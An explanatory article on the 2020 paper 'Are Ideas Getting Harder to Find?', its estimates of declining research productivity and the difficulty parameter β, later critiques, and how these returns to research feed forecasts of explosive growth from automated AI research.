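# "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and the returns to research in forecasts of AI-driven growth

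## What the 2020 paper measured and what it found

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) is an article in the *American Economic Review* by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It compares how much research people do with how fast the thing they are working on improves, for the US economy, several technologies and a large number of firms. Research effort rose steeply in almost every case, while the pace of improvement mostly stayed flat or fell. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have since used the article's equation and numbers to estimate how growth would change if machines did the research. For example, the projections in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combine estimates from the article with much faster growth in the number of researchers, most of them AI systems.

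"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2022) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. If a fixed research workforce can sustain that growth, a government that permanently enlarges the workforce gets permanently faster growth. If it cannot, the steady 2% has depended on an expanding research workforce, and growth will slow when that workforce grows more slowly.

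### Two equations for the production of ideas

Economists usually measure a whole economy's technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If output rises 3% in a year while the combined inputs rise 1%, TFP has risen about 2%, and economists attribute that 2% to better technology and better ways of organising work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) stress in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods, that TFP is estimated from a model rather than observed directly, so it depends on the model's assumptions, such as how much growth is due to schooling.

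An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the technology already reached. Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 contains the simplest one:

(dA/dt)/A = α·S

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the amount it rises per unit of time, so the left side is the growth rate of technology. S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if the number stays constant, technology grows at a constant rate forever. An "idea" here means a proportional improvement in productivity, such as a 1 percent increase from any starting level.

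Charles Jones proposed a more general form in 1995:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·S^λ

θ is again a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, governs how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. Below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, governs how fast a given research effort yields less proportional progress as the technology advances. With β = 0 and λ = 1 the equation collapses into Romer's. With β above 0, each further percent costs more research than the last, and a constant number of researchers delivers a growth rate that keeps sinking.

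Some economists write the same law for dA/dt instead of the growth rate, with A raised to a power φ. Jones points out that the two versions are identical when β = 1 − φ. Converting between them helps separate two meanings of "harder". If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers add absolute amounts of technology, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant with the same research effort. If β exceeds 1, even a fixed absolute gain requires more research as technology advances.

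### Counting researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. In Romer's equation this ratio is a constant, α, so plotting it over time and looking for a trend tests the equation.

The denominator, research effort, is hard to measure because the usable data are mostly on spending, which covers laboratory equipment and computing as well as people's time. In slides for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) divide spending by the wage of skilled workers, measured by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the money could hire, with higher-paid researchers given more weight.

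The paper also gives a theoretical reason for dividing research spending by wages instead of a price index. If research uses goods as its input, a fixed share of national income buys more of them each year as technology improves, so real research spending rises even in an economy where Romer's constant growth holds exactly. Growth per inflation-adjusted dollar would then fall every year, wrongly suggesting that ideas were getting harder to find. Wages rise with technology, so dividing by them removes this upward drift in measured research spending.

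The wage series also has a flaw. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less exceptional. If so, graduate pay understates the rise in the price of a researcher of constant quality, and the calculation overstates the growth of research effort. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues repeated the calculations with wages growing one percentage point a year faster, and again with GDP per person in place of the wage. These changes reduced the estimated annual fall in research productivity for the whole economy from about 5% to 4.1% and 4.4% respectively, which is still far from constant productivity.

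Jones had made the national comparison in 1995. Several economists who defended constant research productivity, among them Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young, responded in the late 1990s that the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product has a team of the same size as before and could keep improving at the same rate. Research productivity would collapse in the national total even though no team had become less productive, and subsidies that enlarged the teams would still raise growth permanently. Testing this argument requires data on individual product lines, which Bloom and colleagues set out to examine. Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, gives the argument as the reason for writing the 2020 article.

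Product-level data can mislead in the opposite direction. Research productivity may fall within each technology without falling across the whole economy, because the economy moves on to new technologies, as it did from steam engines to electricity and then to semiconductors. Evidence at both levels is therefore useful, and the article reports both.

### The whole economy and Moore's law

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research output as TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s. They measure research effort as investment in intellectual property products, as recorded in the national accounts, divided by the skilled wage. They find that research effort rose 23-fold (4.3% a year) and research productivity fell 41-fold (5.1% a year). Research productivity fell by more than effort rose because TFP growth slowed to a little over half its starting rate.

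Americans also use ideas from abroad, so counting only American research is arguably too narrow. In the paper's appendix, a headcount of US researchers tracks the spending series closely, and adding researchers in other rich countries, or in China and Russia, gives a decline in research productivity that is about as large or larger.

Moore's law is the paper's main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year, continuously compounded. To measure research input, Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Motorola and about thirty other companies. They used the share of each firm's patents in the semiconductor class to decide how much of its budget to count, because conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba do much research unrelated to chips. Growth stayed at 35% from 1971 to 2014 while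 research effort grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The industry had to double its research roughly every decade to maintain that growth rate.

The direction of the 18-fold fall is very solid, but its size is much less so. Bloom and colleagues tried several other definitions, and the fall ranged from 5-fold, with the semiconductor industry's TFP as output and a narrow count of research, to roughly 350-fold when they counted only Intel's research. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow measure of input starts from almost nothing and so grows far faster than a broad one. The Intel figure illustrates this problem, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971.

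### Crops, medicine and firms

For crops, output is the growth of average US yields per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of bad weather and pests. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The narrow measure of input covers public and private research on the seed itself, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds research on protecting the crop, chiefly herbicides and pesticides. The figures from Bloom and colleagues run from 1969 to about 2010.

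| Crop | Seed research: effort | Seed research: productivity | With crop protection: effort | With crop protection: productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

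Research productivity for corn fell 52-fold or 12-fold, depending on whether pesticide research counts as research on corn yields, and neither choice is obviously right. Cotton is the exception. Its yield growth sped up enough over the period that research productivity rose by 1.3% a year on the broad measure, which includes pesticide research.

Bloom and colleagues measured output differently for medicine. For new drugs, they counted the new molecular entities (compounds that are not variants of an existing drug) that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Approvals show very little trend, while drug companies' research effort grew 6% a year from 1970, or nearly 15-fold in all. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then recovered somewhat, and was down about 5-fold by 2014. Bloom and colleagues concede that a raw count of approvals treats a blockbuster and a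 marginal compound alike, so they put more weight on their results for particular diseases.

For diseases, the paper measures output as years of life saved per thousand people, calculated from falling death rates. It measures input as the number of scientific publications on the disease, or alternatively only those that report clinical trials. Research productivity for heart disease fell 5.3-fold based on all publications and 25-fold based on trials. For breast cancer, it fell 8.2-fold and 23-fold. For cancer as a whole, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, and the net decline over the full period was only 1.2-fold based on all publications, or 4.8-fold based on trials.

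These medical series measure approvals and years of life as amounts, whereas the series for chip density and crop yields measure percentage growth. Under Romer's equation, a constant number of researchers should produce larger amounts over time, so a fall in the amount per researcher is, if anything, stronger evidence of declining research productivity.

The last cases are firms. The paper took research budgets from Compustat, a commercial database of publicly traded companies, and used growth in sales, stock-market value or employment as a stand-in for new ideas. Among 469 firms with three decades of data, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity as measured by sales fell 9.2-fold, or 11% a year. Only about 3% of firms had roughly constant research productivity. A second sample, from US Census data, also shows a decline. Sales are a loose proxy for ideas because they also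 depend on a firm's rivals and customers. The size of the fall ranges from 2.5-fold to 18-fold in the paper's own checks, depending on the sample and measure. The same approach gives similar results outside the United States. In a sample of firms described in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, research productivity fell 5.2% a year on average. It fell faster in China, where the number of effective researchers at listed firms grew 21.9% a year between 2001 and 2019.

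Bloom and colleagues also considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, the price of light, solar panels and genome sequencing, but dropped them because they could not work out whose research to count. The price of light, for example, fell thanks to work on generators as well as on bulbs. Technologies that depend heavily on research done elsewhere are therefore less likely to appear in the paper. The main result is largely protected from such problems because it rests on a crude contrast between growth rates with no upward trend and research effort with a steep one. Disputes over whether patent data show a different pattern, or whether the average researcher has become less able, are more about how to interpret the contrast than whether it exists.

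### From growth rates to β

Falling research productivity rules out Romer's form of the equation, at least for these cases. It does not yet give a value for β. That takes one more step. Set λ = 1 and divide both sides of Jones's equation by S. Research productivity then equals θ·A^(−β), so each 1% rise in A lowers it by β percent, and

β = (annual fall in research productivity) / (annual growth of the technology)

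Under Moore's law, chip density grew at a steady 35% a year, so research productivity fell exactly as fast as research effort grew, 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell 5.1% a year while TFP grew a little over 1.6% a year on average, which gives a β of about 3.1. Jones puts β at around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

Chips, the article's most famous example of falling research productivity, have the mildest diminishing returns of all. Their research productivity fell quickly because the technology improved by 35% a year for four decades, so even mild diminishing returns added up. Each doubling of chip density raised the research needed for the next one by about 14%. A doubling of the whole economy's TFP, at a β of 3.1, would multiply the research needed to sustain the same growth rate more than eightfold. Had chips improved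 only as fast as TFP, their research productivity would have fallen by about 0.3% a year.

Comparing the β for chips with the β for the whole economy needs some care, because β depends on the unit of measurement, and one is based on transistor counts and the other on TFP. Measuring chips by the square of their density would double the growth rate and halve β, with no change in the underlying facts. The closest to a like-for-like comparison uses TFP for both, and the gap remains. β is 0.3 for the semiconductor industry under both alternative wage series, against 2.5 and 2.6 for the whole economy.

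With a value for β, we can also answer the opening question in years. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the equation implies that the growth rate halves after 1/(β × initial growth rate) years. For the US economy, the first halving takes about 20 years and the next takes another 40, because research gets harder more slowly when progress is slower. For chips, the first halving takes about 15 years.

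All of this assumes λ = 1. Bloom and colleagues chose that value partly because economists have no agreed figure for λ, and partly because the estimates are easy to adjust for other values. If researchers do get in each other's way, crowding explains some of the apparent difficulty, and β is lower. With λ = 3/4, the estimate for the whole economy drops from 3.1 to 2.4. Under steady growth the data identify only the ratio of λ to β, which is the quantity that matters most for AI forecasts.

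Erdil and colleagues call this method of dividing one growth rate by another "naive" and suitable only for rough estimates. It works best when both series grow steadily, and it gives no error bars. They also warn that in many fields no available measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research effort makes no difference. The β of 3.1 and the 0.2 for chips are both best read as approximations that depend on the equation being right.

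Bloom and colleagues remark that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For chips, only the percentage gain per researcher shrank. Density rose around three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research rose 18-fold, so the average researcher at the end of the period added over a hundred thousand times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971. For the economy as a whole, the original title fits better. There β is near 3, well above 1, which means that even fixed absolute improvements in productivity now need more research than they once did.

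## Whether falling research productivity means that ideas are harder to find

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research effort rose steeply and growth did not rise with it. The paper treats growth as a measure of the flow of new ideas, so it concludes that each idea now takes more effort, presumably because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Critics mostly accept the two trends but dispute whether effort rose as much as it seems after adjusting for researchers' ability, whether steady percentage growth is the right yardstick, and whether growth measures ideas at all.

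The decline in research productivity also appears outside the United States. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) repeated the calculation with three decades of firm data from Germany and China and found declines in both. A later essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2023), put the fall in China at 23.8% a year. At that rate research productivity halves every 3 years, compared with every 13 years at Germany's 5.2%.

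It is hard to tell from the Chinese figure whether ideas are getting harder to find. Research at Chinese listed firms expanded by about a fifth every year, so growth rates would have had to rise just as fast to keep research productivity constant. A boom in research spending can therefore produce a very steep decline on this measure even where firms still have plenty of foreign technology to learn from. The replication confirms that research productivity fell but doesn't explain why.

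### Less able researchers

Research has grown partly by drawing in people who would once have done other work. The share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10% in 1960 to about 37% in 2017. If the most able people were already graduates, the newcomers lower the average ability of researchers, and a count of researchers overstates the growth of research effort. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% over this period.

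The correction for ability lowers β substantially. In their data, the number of researchers grew 2.6% a year. Dividing that by TFP growth of 1.5% gives a β of about 1.7, compared with 3.1 in Bloom and colleagues, whose spending-based series grew faster than this headcount. After the correction, research effort grew only about 1.4% a year, and β drops to 0.93. In Jones's model, long-run growth equals population growth divided by β (with λ = 1). With population growing 1% a year, the correction raises predicted long-run income growth from 0.58% to 1.08%.

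Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitional. The average ability of researchers stops falling once the share of workers in research stops rising, though it does not recover.

Research ability can't be observed directly, so Ekerdt and Wu estimate it from pay. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. But this matters little to the estimate, because the share of graduates who became researchers fell. Almost all of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. Ekerdt and Wu infer the size of this effect from the widening spread of pay among graduates, assuming, as they acknowledge, that differences in ability account for all of the widening. If other forces contributed, the 49% is too high. In the model's favour, its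 implications for the pay advantage of graduates closely match an earlier independent estimate.

Some more direct evidence points the same way. In a supplemental appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare test scores in two surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997. The scores of those who became scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later survey, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for patent year. But the patent evidence is ambiguous, because less experience could produce the same pattern, and so could a growing burden of knowledge, where newcomers must learn more before they can contribute. Such a burden is itself one way for ideas to get harder to find.

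Even taken at face value, the fall in researchers' ability is too small to explain the whole decline in research productivity. A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, while research productivity fell by 5.1% a year in the whole economy and 6.8% a year for chips. Falling ability might explain about a quarter of the economy-wide decline and a smaller share of the decline for chips.

### Whether growth should be exponential

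In defining research productivity, Bloom and colleagues treat constant percentage growth as the normal output of a constant number of researchers. The economist Brad DeLong has questioned that benchmark. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, proposes that TFP rises by about the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage. The growth rate then falls towards zero even though the yearly gains never shrink. Philippon finds that, over the long run, the size of the yearly gain changed only occasionally, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

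In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) support this for the United States with a statistical comparison of the two models. The evidence favored the additive model even when they initially gave it a low probability. They also find that professional forecasters' predictions fit additive growth better than exponential growth.

If TFP growth is additive, as Philippon argues, a falling growth rate is not in itself a sign of trouble. But research effort still rose 23-fold. Even if US TFP had risen by the same amount every year since the 1930s, the amount added per researcher would have fallen 23-fold, which means a β above 1. For the whole economy, Philippon's objection therefore changes what counts as normal growth, but ideas still come out as harder to find.

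The additive model also needs those occasional jumps to fit earlier centuries. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks much like a curve that bends upwards, so the case against exponential growth is weaker over centuries than over decades.

### Patents as a measure of ideas

A firm's sales and a country's TFP depend on much besides new ideas, including competition and regulation. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines separately how much research it takes to produce an idea and how much growth an idea brings. It uses patents to measure ideas and matches them to confidential US Census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. The familiar puzzle appears in these records, with research spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

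Patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, but among publicly traded firms alone they ended below it, as earlier studies had led economists to expect. The difference arises partly because patenting moved away from the firms that economists usually study. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, as firms in software, professional services and wholesale gained share.

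Fort and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of patents to research spending, the percentage rise in a firm's patents that goes with a 1% rise in its research spending. It rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 by the 2010s, so a firm that spent 10% more on research had about 2.5% more patents in the earlier period and nearly 5% more in the later one. The estimates are not causal, since something else might lead a firm to increase both research and patenting. They are mostly flat or rising when the payroll of laboratories and technical offices is used in place of research spending.

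A defender of the 2020 paper can reply that a patent no longer represents the same amount of progress, since firms may now patent smaller inventions or the patent office may approve them more readily. Fort and colleagues try to address this by counting both the citations patents receive from other firms and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then lost much of that gain. Fort and colleagues also concede that patents cover only some ideas. Unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be getting scarcer.

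There is also a gap between these results and β. Patents per dollar measure new ideas per unit of research, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure the growth rate per unit of research. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, the first quantity is

(dA/dt)/S = θ·A^(1−β)

If A counts patents, a rise in patents per researcher means that β is below 1, but not that it is 0. If β were 0, as in Romer's equation, patents per researcher should have risen as fast as the total stock of patents, which is a much stricter condition. Fort and colleagues note that their finding need not mean that extra research raises the growth rate of ideas. The elasticity is weak evidence about β, because it is closer to a firm-level version of λ.

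The effect of β would appear in the general trend in patenting that remains after accounting for each firm's own research. Fort and colleagues estimated this trend in 18 ways and found a clear decline in only two, but one of those two is the most obvious comparison, patents granted against research spending. In that comparison, patents rose much more slowly than expected from the growth in spending, which Fort and colleagues accept as some support for the view that patents are getting harder to obtain.

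### From ideas to growth

Patents also remained associated with growth. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points, which is evidence against the view that patents have become worthless. But the growth that firms had in common, after accounting for their own patents, size and age, declined from the early 1990s on.

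Fort and colleagues suggest that knowledge may be spreading less between firms, perhaps because very large firms have become better at keeping rivals out. They also note that their sales figures cover only American establishments, so the figures exclude gains from products that firms design at home and manufacture abroad. But "growth from other sources" is a leftover category that includes whatever firms gain from everyone else's ideas. If new ideas have become narrower and less useful to other firms, that would also reduce this growth, and many people would describe that as good ideas getting harder to find.

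Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They ask why managers have not noticed and cut their research budgets if research productivity inside firms is falling 8 to 10% a year. Falling productivity would not necessarily lead managers to do this, because a 1% improvement is worth more money in a larger market, so firms can sensibly pay more for it. Their stronger evidence comes from Census records for manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They find that the extra revenue from an additional dollar of accumulated research has roughly doubled since the 1970s.

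Ando and colleagues argue that productivity growth did not take off because research loses its value faster than it used to. A firm should keep investing until the return on the last dollar just covers its costs, which are interest, the after-tax price of research and the loss of value when rivals bring out something better. Interest rates and after-tax research costs fell, so if returns nevertheless doubled, the loss of value must have sped up. Ando and colleagues did not observe this directly, but they also find that firms respond more strongly than before to rivals' research by cutting their own. An early example of the risk is VisiCalc, the first personal-computer spreadsheet, which had more than 18 rivals within a few years and lost its lead to Lotus.

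Faster obsolescence explains why a firm's gains do not last. It less clearly explains flat growth across the economy, because customers keep the better product even when the maker of its predecessor fails. In the standard model that Ando and colleagues build on, growth is the rate at which new products replace old ones multiplied by the size of each improvement. If replacement sped up and growth did not, the average improvement must have shrunk. It may have become easier to find a replacement for an existing product but harder to find a large improvement.

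These arguments about markets do little to weaken the 2020 paper's evidence on chips and crops, because transistor density and yields per acre measure the technology itself, regardless of how competitive the industry is. Fort and colleagues accept that progress within a maturing field can level off, and they cite the same case studies as evidence. For single technologies, falling research productivity is therefore fairly good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. For the whole economy, the β of 3.1 probably reflects a mix of scarcer ideas, less able researchers and whatever has weakened growth outside research.

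### What each explanation implies for automated research

If ideas are harder to find, AI researchers face the same β as human ones. A large number of them could speed up progress for a time, but each further percent of progress would take more research than the last.

If researchers' ability fell, the same decline need not occur with AI, because a developer can run many equally able copies of one system. The β estimated from uncorrected headcounts would then be too high for AI. Replacing 1.7 with Ekerdt and Wu's 0.93 nearly doubles the number of times technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. The copies could still waste effort by pursuing the same ideas, which would lower λ.

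If markets or regulation hold growth back, the effect of automated research depends on how they do it. If they subtract a fixed amount from growth each year but leave the value of a new idea unchanged, more ideas from AI would still raise growth, as the steady link between patents and sales suggests. But if ideas no longer spread beyond the firms that own them, or if firms use AI mostly to make each other's products obsolete, automated research could produce many ideas and add little to the economy, much as it would in a model of an automated economy with a bottleneck.

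## When automated research makes growth explosive

With human researchers, Jones's equation gives a growth rate of θ·A^(−β)·S^λ. To hold it constant, the rise in S^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. With λ = 1 and the β of 3.1 for the whole US economy, r is about 0.32. A research workforce growing 4% a year then sustains technological growth of about 1.3% a year. A higher r would raise that rate, but growth would still not accelerate, because better technology does not produce more researchers.

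### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

If AI does the research, better technology does produce more researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest case. Let A be software efficiency, meaning here the amount of AI labour that a given amount of computing yields, and let c be a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then c·A. Putting that in place of S gives

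growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·(c·A)^λ = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

Only the last factor changes over time. When A doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Suppose λ = 1 and software efficiency initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 110% a year, which would triple it in a year if the rate held. The table gives efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

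| Years | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.2 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 220 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 81 | 23 |

At β = 0.8, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 1/(0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.5, years, after which the model diverges. At β = 1.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The three paths are still close together after a year, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early data on the pace of progress.

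An r below 1 still allows a lot of progress. Growth slows, but A has no upper limit in the equation. Automation may also multiply research effort when it arrives, causing a burst of growth that can be large even if it fades. If the stock of chips grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the chip growth rate, or five times for β = 1.2. A chip stock growing 10% a year would then sustain software growth of 50% a year.

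The threshold of 1 applies only when A measures AI labour per unit of computing. Epoch AI warns that when r is estimated from other kinds of efficiency, such as the computing needed to train a model, it does not have to exceed 1 for the same result. The equation also assumes that research needs only cognitive labour, although experiments use chips as well.

### Acceleration without infinity

Nobody expects AI software to become infinitely efficient after 4.5 years. The usual view is that some physical or practical limit takes over first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the infinity is partly a product of the mathematics, even before any such limit. (Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but is a different number.)

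Growth can outrun every exponential and never diverge. If dA/dt = A·log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit. But whether A reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the total time the climb takes. For dA/dt = f(A), that time is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

For A·log(A) the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date, growing as an exponential of an exponential. Among smooth equations, this kind of growth is a narrow case between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case when the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

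An AI system has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that period. A can become infinite in finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet this condition because they add up to 2, while the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on grows without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets the condition. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

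A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee that growth diverges at a finite date, because cycles of fixed length can each deliver more doublings than the last. In the example with β = 0.8, if improvements take effect only once every three months, efficiency after four years is about 400 times its starting level instead of 40,000 times. Growth still accelerates, from less than threefold in the first year to about eightfold in the fourth. So r above 1 remains a good test for acceleration, but the date at which the smooth equation diverges is a poor forecast.

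### When output buys more machines

The analysis so far has held the number of chips fixed. But faster technological progress raises output, and some of that output pays for more machines, including the chips that run AI researchers. This second feedback loop makes the condition for explosive growth much easier to meet.

Suppose that output equals A·K^a, where K is the stock of machines and the exponent a measures how much a larger stock adds when everything else stays the same. Fixed shares of output pay for new machines and for research. In steady growth, machines and research effort then grow as fast as output does. Each 1% of output growth brings r% more technology and, through the extra machines, another a% of output. Growth explodes if

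a + r > 1

Machines account for very roughly a third of income today, which suggests an a of about 1/3. With r at 0.32, a + r is about 0.65, which is below 1, so growth would not explode even if research could use machines in place of scarce people. If machines could do all the work that people do, doubling them would double output, so a would equal 1. Any r above zero would then be enough, and growth would accelerate even if ideas were very hard to find, because the research workforce would grow along with the economy. If land or some other fixed input limited a to 0.9, r would only need to exceed 0.1.

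Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built much of the early case for AI-driven explosive growth on this mechanism. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines "explosive" as growth in world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. By this definition, growth could accelerate for decades and level off at 10% without ever becoming explosive.

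The report surveys many growth models instead of relying on one value of r, and finds that, for plausible parameter values, most of them accelerate once capital can replace labour. It also cites the period before about 1880, when more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. From the late 19th century, though, families in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer. This broke the link from output to population, and growth in output per person settled at about 2% a year. AI workers would restore the link, since more output could buy more of them.

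The historical argument is open to dispute. Davidson supports it with evidence from five isolated regions, whose ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But a model of smoothly accelerating growth, fitted by his colleague David Roodman, underpredicts growth around the industrial revolution, which looks more like a one-off jump. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He combined a chance above 30% of sufficiently advanced AI with a chance above a third that such AI would cause explosive growth.

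Open Philanthropy published Davidson's second model in 2023. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to 100%. Davidson's best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much "effective compute", the product of software efficiency, computing per dollar and spending on the largest training run. The model uses equations like Jones's to calculate how research effort improves software and hardware, and automation increases that effort. In the best-guess scenario, the transition takes about 12 years with human effort alone and about 5 with help from AI. Across many simulations with varied assumptions, the median is about 3 years, and in a tenth of them the transition takes less than 10 months.

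Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which builds on Davidson's second report, takes that report's evidence to imply an r of about 5 for hardware. This agrees with a β of 0.2. The full *Takeoff speeds report* also includes a bottleneck for the wider economy, because even unlimited cognitive labour multiplies GDP by only about four when technology and physical capital are held fixed. In this model, AI capabilities can therefore take off well before GDP does.

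Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model combines a similar account of AI development with a full growth model. It calculates how much the economy would invest, including in chips, instead of taking spending as given.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Software, hardware and general research can each fall short of the threshold and still exceed it together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for this. The supply of AI labour depends on software efficiency, hardware quality and the money available for chips. If AI does a share f of the research in some field, 1% more AI labour raises research effort there by f%. With λ = 1, that eventually raises the field's technology by f/β percent, which feeds back into the supply of AI labour. For the three kinds of research, growth explodes if

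f(software)/β(software) + f(hardware)/β(hardware) + f(general)/β(general) > 1

If β is 1 for software (close to an estimate from computer chess), 0.2 for hardware (from Moore's law), and 3.1 for general research (from US productivity), automating software research alone reaches the threshold only at 100% automation. Hardware research alone reaches it at 20%, because 0.2/0.2 = 1. General research alone never reaches it, because even full automation contributes only 1/3.1, or 0.32.

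If AI does the same share of all three kinds of research, the sum is 6.3 times that share, and the threshold is 16%. If AI also does the same share of the work of producing ordinary goods, the sum rises by that share, not divided by any β, and the threshold falls to just under 14%. Higher output also pays for more ordinary machines and buildings. If these earn a third of income, they raise the contribution of general research by half, and the threshold falls to 13%.

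The 13% threshold is low mostly because of hardware, which contributes 5 of the 7.5 units in the final sum. If β for hardware were 0.4, the threshold would rise to 20%. Chip designers may be approaching the limits of current technology. Forethought lowers its estimate of r for this reason but still expects it to be comfortably above 1. It estimates about a 65% chance that better chip designs alone would make AI progress accelerate, about 80% for robots building more chips alone, and about 90% for software, chip design and chip production together. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

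The threshold is also a poor guide to when growth becomes explosive, because growth accelerates very slowly just above it. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of everything else. The sum in that case is about 1.3, and their model diverges within six years.

### Weak links and the speed of automation

In this sum, each automated share stays constant however cheap AI labour becomes. That is reasonable only if plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that it usually can't. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can replace another, is 0.3. At any value below 1, a shortage of any one task limits output, even if machines do all the others infinitely well. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic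 Future*, gives an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The effect on output is easy to calculate. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1%. Doing the same for a third of the economy, a rough stand-in for all cognitive work, would add less than 20%.

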